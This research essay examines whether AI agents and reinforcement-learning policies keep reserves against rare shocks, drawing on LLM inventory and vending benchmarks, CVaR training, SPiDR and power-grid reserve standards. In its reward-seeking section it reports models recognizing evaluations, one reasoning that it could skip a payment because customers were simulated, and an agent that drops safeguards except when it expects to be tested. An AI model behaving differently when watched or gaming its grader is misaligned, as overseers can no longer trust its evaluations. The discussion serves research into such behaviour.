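Zhao and colleagues gave five models from 2024 and 2025 the newsvendor problem, with a product whose high profit margin made a reserve worthwhile. They described each model's order q as

q = μ + (1 − α)(q* − μ),

where μ is mean demand, q* is the best order and α measures how strongly the model sticks to the mean. At α = 0 the model orders the best amount, and at α = 1 it holds no reserve.

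GPT-4o's α was 1 with one wording of the task and 0.925 with another. GPT-4.1's was 0.405 and DeepSeek-V3's was 1.375, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did not anchor on the mean at all. If mean demand were 100 and the best order 126, GPT-4o would order 100 or 102, depending on the wording, GPT-4.1 would order 115, and DeepSeek-V3 would order 90, which is less than mean demand.

Without further training, a prompt telling Qwen-2.5-72B to reflect before answering lowered its α from 0.7 to about 0.25, which raised its reserve from 30% to about 75% of the best reserve. A sensible reserve in such a test may therefore come from the text the model was trained on and how the tester words the question, rather than from varied training.

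In a longer task, stock carried over from one period to the next, and both demand and delivery times were random.

| Model | Average stock, in periods of demand | Share of periods with a shortage | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.4 | 25% | 332 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.1 | 29% | 542 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 6.8 | 26% | 649 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.7 | 54% | 794 |
| GPT-4o | 4.6 | 46% | 1,090 |

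Qwen held almost three times as much stock as GPT-4.1 on average but ran short just as often. A high average can come from orders that arrive late and then pile up, so it doesn't show that stock was available when needed.

### Noticing a shock and preparing for one

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested newer models on a harder version of the problem. Each model ordered stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks while six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and the health of a supplier, changed. The model received noisy warning signs of these changes and had to explain every order in writing. Sea freight took at least three weeks. Each unit the importer was short cost $20, and each spare unit cost $1 a week.

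They compared the models with two programs. One is a simple rule that orders up to a fixed target every week, regardless of warning signs. The other calculates the probability of each hidden condition from the information given to the model, simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest action. The skill score is 0 for a model whose costs equal the simple rule's and 1 for a model whose costs equal the second program's.

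| Model | Skill score | Runs cheaper than the simple rule | Hidden shocks noticed | Shortages in weeks with a correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 88% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 88% | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | −0.13 | 21 of 50 | 87% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.23 | 28 of 50 | 84% | 26% |

All four models detected most shocks, usually in the week they began, so the differences in cost came mainly from how the models responded. In weeks they had diagnosed correctly, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 ran short no more often than the other two, but their total costs were higher than the simple rule's. Deb and Krishnan's reading of individual runs suggests that these two models overpaid for protection. When a canal closed for two weeks in one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fixed its freight rates for four weeks, flew in extra units, and ordered 80 more by sea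 when it already had 117 in transit and was selling about 20 a week. It was still paying for these measures after the canal reopened.

Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake in a run where the port was congested for eight weeks. It had no stock on hand and 104 units in transit, and it ordered nothing because it was counting on those units to meet demand, even though they were stuck behind the congestion it had identified. Its total was still above the simple rule's target, which is about 93 units for stock on hand and in transit combined.

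The simple rule also keeps a small reserve of 13 units, less than one week's sales, beyond the 80 units of demand expected over the four weeks it plans for. A larger reserve isn't obviously better, because holding another 20 units throughout would cost $520, while a normal week with no stock costs $400 in missed sales. The extra stock would have to prevent about 1.3 such weeks to pay for itself. Deb and Krishnan measured cost, speed of diagnosis and shortages. We can't tell from these measures whether the better models held more stock before a shock or reacted more sensibly to it.

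### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. Suppliers may cheat, deliver late or go out of business. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than 10 days in a row. The fees alone would use up the money in 250 days, so a model that does nothing won't last the year. Under the instructions, only the final bank balance counts, so leftover stock is worth nothing.

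Models have improved quickly on Vending-Bench. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Grok 4.3 lost nearly all its starting money and finished with an average of $35, while Grok 4.7 finished with $10,537. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that by mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with $15,515. Andon Labs finds that the best models tend to work steadily all year and find goods at low prices, so a high balance isn't a sign of a large reserve.

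Some of the failures do look like a lack of protection. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* recounts that GPT-5.1 once paid a supplier before it had the order details, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. In an earlier trial with a real vending kiosk, Claude started with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin after purchases that included a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. In RetailBench, a simulated supermarket that Deb and Krishnan describe, only a few models stayed in business for the full 180 days.

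Claude Fable 5.2 was unusually cautious but finished only twelfth, with $9,628. In comments that thezvi quotes, Andon Labs reports that the model recognized the benchmark and treated supplier failures as tests. It placed small orders, so it missed bulk discounts. Andon Labs says this explains only part of the low score, because the model also paid 40% more for goods and struggled with memory.

Small orders keep more cash in the bank and limit the loss if a supplier disappears with the money. They can also leave fewer goods in the storeroom if the next delivery is late. Ordering in small amounts can therefore build up the cash reserve while running down the stock reserve, and the final balance doesn't show either effect.

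### Varied training and reward-seeking

Fable 5.2's suspicions suggest a problem with training as well as testing. Working out what the grader checks, and then doing it, raises the score in almost every environment, while keeping spare stock helps only in environments that have stock. A model is reward-seeking if it chooses actions because it expects them to score well. Redwood Research describes this as one of many motivations that reinforcement learning can strengthen when they lead to highly rewarded actions. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

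Suppose, as a simplification, that training has 1,000 steps and a habit becomes 1% stronger at each step where it raises the score. Reward-seeking raises the score at every step but starts 1,000 times weaker than the habit of keeping spare stock.

| Environments, only one of them a shop | Final strength of keeping spare stock | Final strength of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,959 | 21 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 21 |
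| 100 | 1.1 | 21 |

With more environments, the shop gets fewer of the 1,000 steps, while reward-seeking benefits from all of them. *Physics of RL* reports a similar pattern in its toy model, where enough extra variety made reward-seeking dominant even when it started out rarer.

These are models of training, but Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested real language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. As Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains, a model that seeks the grader's approval and one that pursues the task itself behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. To distinguish them, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They then used synthetic documents to teach each version that the grader rewarded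 one thing while the model's users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader rewarded. This suggests that more training of the kind used in the original run can increase reward-seeking, but it doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because all the versions came from the same run.

A reward-seeking agent will keep a reserve only if it expects the grader to count enough of the damage the reserve prevents. In the earlier shop example, a reserve costs 1 a day and a failure without one costs 50. If the supplier fails on 3% of days, going without a reserve costs the owner an average of 1.5 a day, so the shop should hold one. Suppose the agent expects its grader to count the full cost of storage but only half the damage from failures, perhaps because some losses appear after the review. Going without a reserve then lowers its expected score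 by only 0.75 a day, while holding one lowers it by 1, so the agent drops the reserve. In a test where it expects staged failures on 10% of days, it would hold the reserve, so an inspector would find the shop well stocked.

Some evidence suggests that models treat simulations differently. In a talk at AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs showed Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Fable 5.2's caution is weaker evidence of reward-seeking, since it seems to have lowered the score the model was instructed to maximize. But Andon Labs publishes misbehavior as well as balances, so the model may have been trying to do well on a different test.

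### Could a habit of keeping reserves survive?

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce reward-seeking. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that training strengthens whatever reasoning came before a reward. If a model never reasoned about reward during training, training would have no such reasoning to strengthen. An agent that had kept spare stock in thousands of simulated shops might keep doing so out of habit, even when it wasn't being scored.

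The tendencies a model has before reinforcement learning also influence which ones grow, which Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes as a "rich-get-richer" effect. In the calculation above, keeping a reserve lost because it helped in only one environment. If all 100 environments could run short of something, such as stock, money, time or disk space, a general habit of keeping a margin would benefit from all 1,000 steps too, and so would remain 1,000 times stronger than reward-seeking. By this argument, varied shortages matter more than varied tasks. However, the calculation assumes that the model would learn one general habit rather than 100 separate ones.

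Developers can also change what training favors. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers it far from certain that reward-seeking and similar motivations will arise, especially if developers use inoculation prompting. They tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable, so a model that follows instructions can score about as well as one that seeks reward. A reader's comment on *Physics of RL* suggests rewarding the model for staying on task, not only for the result.

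The method of Højmark and colleagues could test these replies on reserves directly. A tester would train two models with equal computing power, one on many kinds of shortage and the other on equally varied tasks without shortages. The tester would then make two copies of each model, teaching one that graders count losses from supplier failures and the other that graders ignore them. All four copies would also learn that the owner wants protection from such failures. Each copy would run the same shop, and the tester would record its stock and cash on the day before an unannounced supplier failure. If the model trained on shortages held more than the other model, whichever belief about graders it had been taught, then training on varied shortages would have taught it to keep a reserve. AIM-Bench, STOCKTAKE and Vending-Bench can't answer this question because they compare finished models whose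 training differed in many ways at once.

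## Is it better to vary the environment or to write the reserve into the objective?

For a rare shock, changing the objective usually gives the designer more control than varying the training environment, but most revised objectives still depend on what the simulator contains. A fixed reserve requirement doesn't, because it sets how much the system must hold regardless of what causes a shortage. However, the reserve may be in the wrong place, which varied training can help correct.

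The table compares the options for a shop with one main supplier.

| Remedy | Example in the shop | What the designer has to know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Varied training | Simulate supplier failures | Which shocks can happen, how often, and how much damage they do |
| Penalty on bad outcomes | Train on the worst 1% of seasons | The same shocks, and how much extra weight bad seasons deserve |
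| Hard constraint | Allow at most two days per season without stock | How to measure harm, how much is acceptable, and how far to trust the simulator |
| Fixed reserve | Hold two weeks of spare stock | Which resource could run short, and how much of it one event could remove |

### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. For example, the 1% CVaR of a shop's costs is the average cost of its most expensive 1% of seasons. At 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average. As the share shrinks toward zero, CVaR approaches the worst case that an adversary would look for.

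Suppose a supplier fails in 1 of 1,000 seasons. A failure costs 500 without a reserve, and a reserve costs 1 per season.

| | No reserve | Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an ordinary season | 0 | 1 |
| Cost of a season with a failure | 500 | 1 |
| Average over 1,000 seasons | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average of the worst 10 seasons | 50 | 1 |

A policy trained on the average holds no reserve, while one trained on the worst 1% of seasons does. The failure occurs in one season in 1,000 but in one in ten of the worst seasons, so training on those seasons gives it 100 times the weight. That can be too much, because the policy would still hold the reserve if a failure caused a loss of only 20. It would then give up 1,000 over 1,000 seasons to prevent an expected loss of 20.

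Training on bad outcomes can also remove a reserve, as happened when the shop with demand between 60 and 140 faced an adversary that lowers profit. If every demand in that range is equally likely, ordering 132 gives the highest average profit, but ordering only about 67 gives the highest average profit over the least profitable 10% of weeks. Here too, the designer has to score the harm from running short as well as the profit.

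CVaR is also harder to optimize over many steps. According to the 2023 paper *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes*, the standard step-by-step method for solving decision problems fails for CVaR. Whether a season ends up among the worst 1% depends on all its costs so far, not just on today's stock. Once the supplier has failed, the season is among the worst 1% whatever happens next, so the policy only has to minimize the average cost of the remaining weeks. If another failure is just as unlikely, rebuilding the reserve that season won't lower that average.

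### EPOpt

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, applied this objective to neural networks. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The computer draws 240 simulators at random and runs the policy for one episode in each.
2. It ranks the episodes by total reward and keeps the worst share, such as the worst 10%.
3. It updates the policy using only those episodes.

Training on the worst episodes from the start was unstable, so the first 100 rounds used every episode. The tests used a simulated hopping robot and varied its mass, joint damping and inertia, and the ground friction. The table shows rewards across a grid of these settings.

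| Training | Average | Median | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average settings | 1,710 | 1,323 | 414 | 352 |
| Random simulators, all episodes | 3,224 | 3,461 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Random simulators, worst 10% | 3,063 | 3,286 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Random simulators, worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,939 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Training on the worst 10% of episodes more than doubled the 10th percentile and lowered the average and the median by about 5%. The random simulators stayed the same, so this hedge came from the change in objective. Narrowing training to the worst 5% raised the lowest results very little and lowered all the others, perhaps because it left only 12 episodes per round to learn from.

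In another test, Rajeswaran and colleagues kept the robot's mass fixed in training and varied only the other settings. The policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower range than when they varied the mass too. They measured only reward, so we can't tell whether the robot kept a margin or reacted better.

Rarer shocks are harder to sample. If a failure happens in 1 of 1,000 episodes, a round of 240 episodes has a 79% chance of containing none, and the worst 10% are then ordinary bad episodes. The designer can simulate failures more often than they really happen and correct for the higher frequency when calculating the CVaR, but only if the designer knows about the failure.

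### Protection against a wrong model

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved that minimizing CVaR also protects against errors in the simulator's probabilities. They model these errors as an adversary who can multiply the probability of each random event, as long as the product of the multipliers along any course of events is at most η. The highest expected cost this adversary can cause equals the average cost of the worst 1/η of outcomes. With η = 100, the adversary can raise the chance of a supplier failure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The shop without a reserve then has an expected cost of 50, the same as its 1% CVaR.

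This adversary has to spread a limited budget over the whole episode, so it is less extreme than the rectangular one, which can choose the worst case at every step. But it can only multiply the simulator's probabilities, and a probability of zero stays zero. The theorem therefore covers shocks that are more common than the designer thought, but it doesn't cover shocks missing from the simulator.

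Chow and colleagues also tested a simulated robot that had to cross a grid with 80 obstacles. On every move, it had a 5% chance of drifting to a random neighboring square. Using the same map, they computed one policy to minimize average cost over all outcomes and a more cautious one to minimize it over the worst 11%. Then they tested both on maps where each obstacle had a 50% chance of being shifted by one square. In 400 runs, the average-cost policy failed more than 120 times and the cautious one failed 5 times. The cautious policy's successful runs had about 4% higher costs.

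This is unusually good evidence of slack. Neither policy received any information that the obstacles had moved, so the cautious robot couldn't have reacted to the change, and its protection must have come from the longer routes it had already planned. Both policies also faced the same random drift in the simulator, so variation alone didn't produce the margin. But the test used a single simple grid and a policy computed almost exactly rather than learned by a neural network.

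### SPiDR and disagreement between simulators

A hard constraint limits harm separately from reward. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected harm stays within a set limit. But training measures that harm in simulation, where it may be lower than in reality.

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, add a margin that depends on how much randomized simulators disagree. At each step of training:

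1. The policy acts in one simulator, which calculates the next state and the safety cost.
2. The program tries the same action from the same state in several simulators with different settings.
3. It measures how much their predictions differ, by adding up the variances of all the components of the next state.
4. It multiplies this disagreement by a constant λ and adds the result to the safety cost.

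The policy has to keep the increased cost within the budget, so training pushes it hardest away from situations where the simulators' predictions differ widely. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, the predictions differed most when the pole was nearly upright, where small differences grow quickly.

The SPiDR paper proves that the real safety cost can't exceed the average simulated cost plus a penalty proportional to the gap between simulated and real next states. So if a policy's simulated cost plus a penalty at least this large is within the safety budget, its real cost is too. The proof assumes that small changes in the state have a limited effect on future safety costs, and that some policy can meet the budget. Nobody can calculate the true gap without real data, so SPiDR uses the disagreement among simulators instead, which works only if the real system is close to the simulated ones.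 If all the simulators leave out the same hazard, they may agree with each other and add almost no penalty for it.

They tested the method on a remote-controlled car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. The car's safety cost counted collisions and leaving the permitted area. The Go1's cost counted every step in which a joint entered the outer quarter of its range of motion. This constraint specifies a reserve directly because it requires the robot to leave that part of each joint's range mostly unused.

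SPiDR stayed within the budget on both real robots. Policies trained with plain randomization met it in simulation but far exceeded it in reality. The extra caution didn't noticeably worsen the Go1's walking. It improved the car's performance, because the car trained with plain randomization often overshot its target.

SPiDR met the constraint in all six simulated tasks, while plain randomization met it in none. In most of these tasks, the test changed something that training had held fixed, such as the length of a pole. More variation didn't necessarily help. When As and colleagues widened the range of a simulated car's throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, plain randomization still broke the constraint.

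They also tried lowering the budget in training without measuring disagreement. The real car's safety cost fell but stayed too high, even with a training budget of zero, which the training algorithm couldn't meet. They also argue that a uniform margin restricts the policy even where the simulator is accurate. Their own method needs a well-chosen λ. They recommend starting with a high value and lowering it in tests on the real robot, so avoiding unnecessary caution takes some real-world data.

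### How large should a fixed reserve be?

Preparing for every shortfall at once sacrifices a lot of performance and is often unnecessary. In *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim (2004) let the designer choose how many uncertain quantities, Γ, the solution must withstand at their worst values simultaneously. They also bounded the probability that this protection is too small.

Suppose a shop expects 10 units from each of 100 suppliers, and each delivery can be up to 2 units above or below that. Covering the worst case for every delivery takes a reserve of 200 units. If the errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, a reserve of 2Γ units is too small with a probability of at most

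e^(−Γ²/200).

With Γ = 31, the reserve is 62 units and the probability that it is too small is below 1%. Raising it to 200 units would protect only against those remaining cases. But if a port strike makes every delivery 2 units short, 62 units cover less than a third of the loss. Holding the smaller reserve safely therefore depends on knowing which failures can happen together.

Power grid operators set the size of their reserves with a rule that needs no probabilities. The *Disturbance Control Standard* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, requires operators to prepare a reserve at least as large as their most severe single contingency. This is the largest loss that one event could cause, such as the failure of the biggest power plant. The required reserve is the same whether the plant stops because of a fire, a frozen pipe or a software error.

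In the western United States, the regional standard from WECC requires a reserve equal to the output of the largest plant or to 3% of demand plus 3% of generation, whichever is greater. An area that generates and uses 20,000 megawatts (MW), with a largest plant of 1,000 MW, therefore needs 1,200 MW of reserve.

A reserve rule also has to specify when the operator may use the reserve. If a shop's policy must never let stock fall below 200 units, the shop can't sell those units even during a strike. NERC requires operators to use their reserve after a large loss and restore it within a set period, and WECC suspends its minimum for the first sixty minutes after an event. NERC also excuses operators from the normal recovery target if combined losses exceed the largest single contingency, so the standard doesn't guarantee protection against several large failures at once.

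### Reserves on paper and in the wrong place

A reserve can meet the requirement and still deliver less than expected. Kimmel (2026), an engineer at the eastern U.S. grid operator PJM, reports that in two events in October 2025, the assigned reserves supplied 79% and 61% of what PJM had counted on. Plants with no assignment raised their output enough to cover the gap, so the grid also had slack that PJM had not assigned.

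PJM's market monitor found similar shortfalls in other events. On November 11, 2025, 83% of the reserve responded, and the listed causes included delayed or mistimed action (Romero Luna and Hyatt, 2026). In a July event, 80% responded, and the listed causes included inaccurate figures for how fast plants could raise output (Romero Luna and Hyatt, 2025). These shortfalls are not evidence of deliberate gaming, but a learned policy rewarded for declared reserves could exploit the same gap between declared and usable reserves, for instance by filling a storeroom with cheap goods that nobody buys.

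PJM has adjusted its reserve requirement based on actual performance. It added 30% in May 2023, according to RTO Insider's *PJM OC Briefs* (2025), and later planned to scale this back. Under rules PJM (2025) presented, the extra amount rises by 10 percentage points if the response averages below 70% over three consecutive qualifying events, up to a total of 130% of the largest unit.

Spare generation is also useless when the grid suddenly has too much power. In 2026, data centers on PJM's grid cut their demand by 3,000 MW within seconds (Savalia, 2026, *3 GW Off PJM, Again*). Varied training might not have prepared an agent for this either. According to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand*, NERC found that grid models couldn't predict how 77% of the data-center load it evaluated would behave in a disturbance. A simulator could randomize that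 behavior, but only once its designer realized that data centers might disconnect together.

Regulators have chosen to write rules for the data centers themselves. POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* reports that in July 2026 the US energy regulator ordered NERC to propose mandatory standards by the end of the year. NERC had warned that sudden drops in data center demand leave little or no time to respond, so the protection has to be in place beforehand.

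### Combining the two

Suppose a chain of shops must hold 100 spare units, and storage costs $1 per unit in one storeroom and $2 in the other. An optimizer will put all 100 units in the cheaper storeroom. If the road from that storeroom closes, the shops can't reach any of the reserve, even though the chain has met the requirement. Training with simulated road closures would penalize this arrangement if shortages cost enough.

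Closures alone might not produce a large enough reserve. If each simulated closure lasts one day, the policy may keep only a day's worth of goods in the second storeroom and run out during a longer strike. If the objective also requires a reserve, that requirement sets the minimum amount, and the closures push the policy to spread the reserve across storerooms or add to it. Training on the worst outcomes keeps rare closures from being averaged out, and a penalty on disagreement between simulators can add margin where they are unreliable.

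A designer can set a fixed requirement only for a resource they can name. That is fairly easy for stock, generating capacity or a joint's range of motion. It is harder for a walking robot's posture or the layout of firebreaks in a forest, where the useful margin depends on how the whole system fits together. In such cases, varied training or a penalty on bad outcomes can produce margins that the designer wouldn't have known to specify. However, the forest layout optimized with risk aversion still had few firebreaks where sparks were rare in the model.
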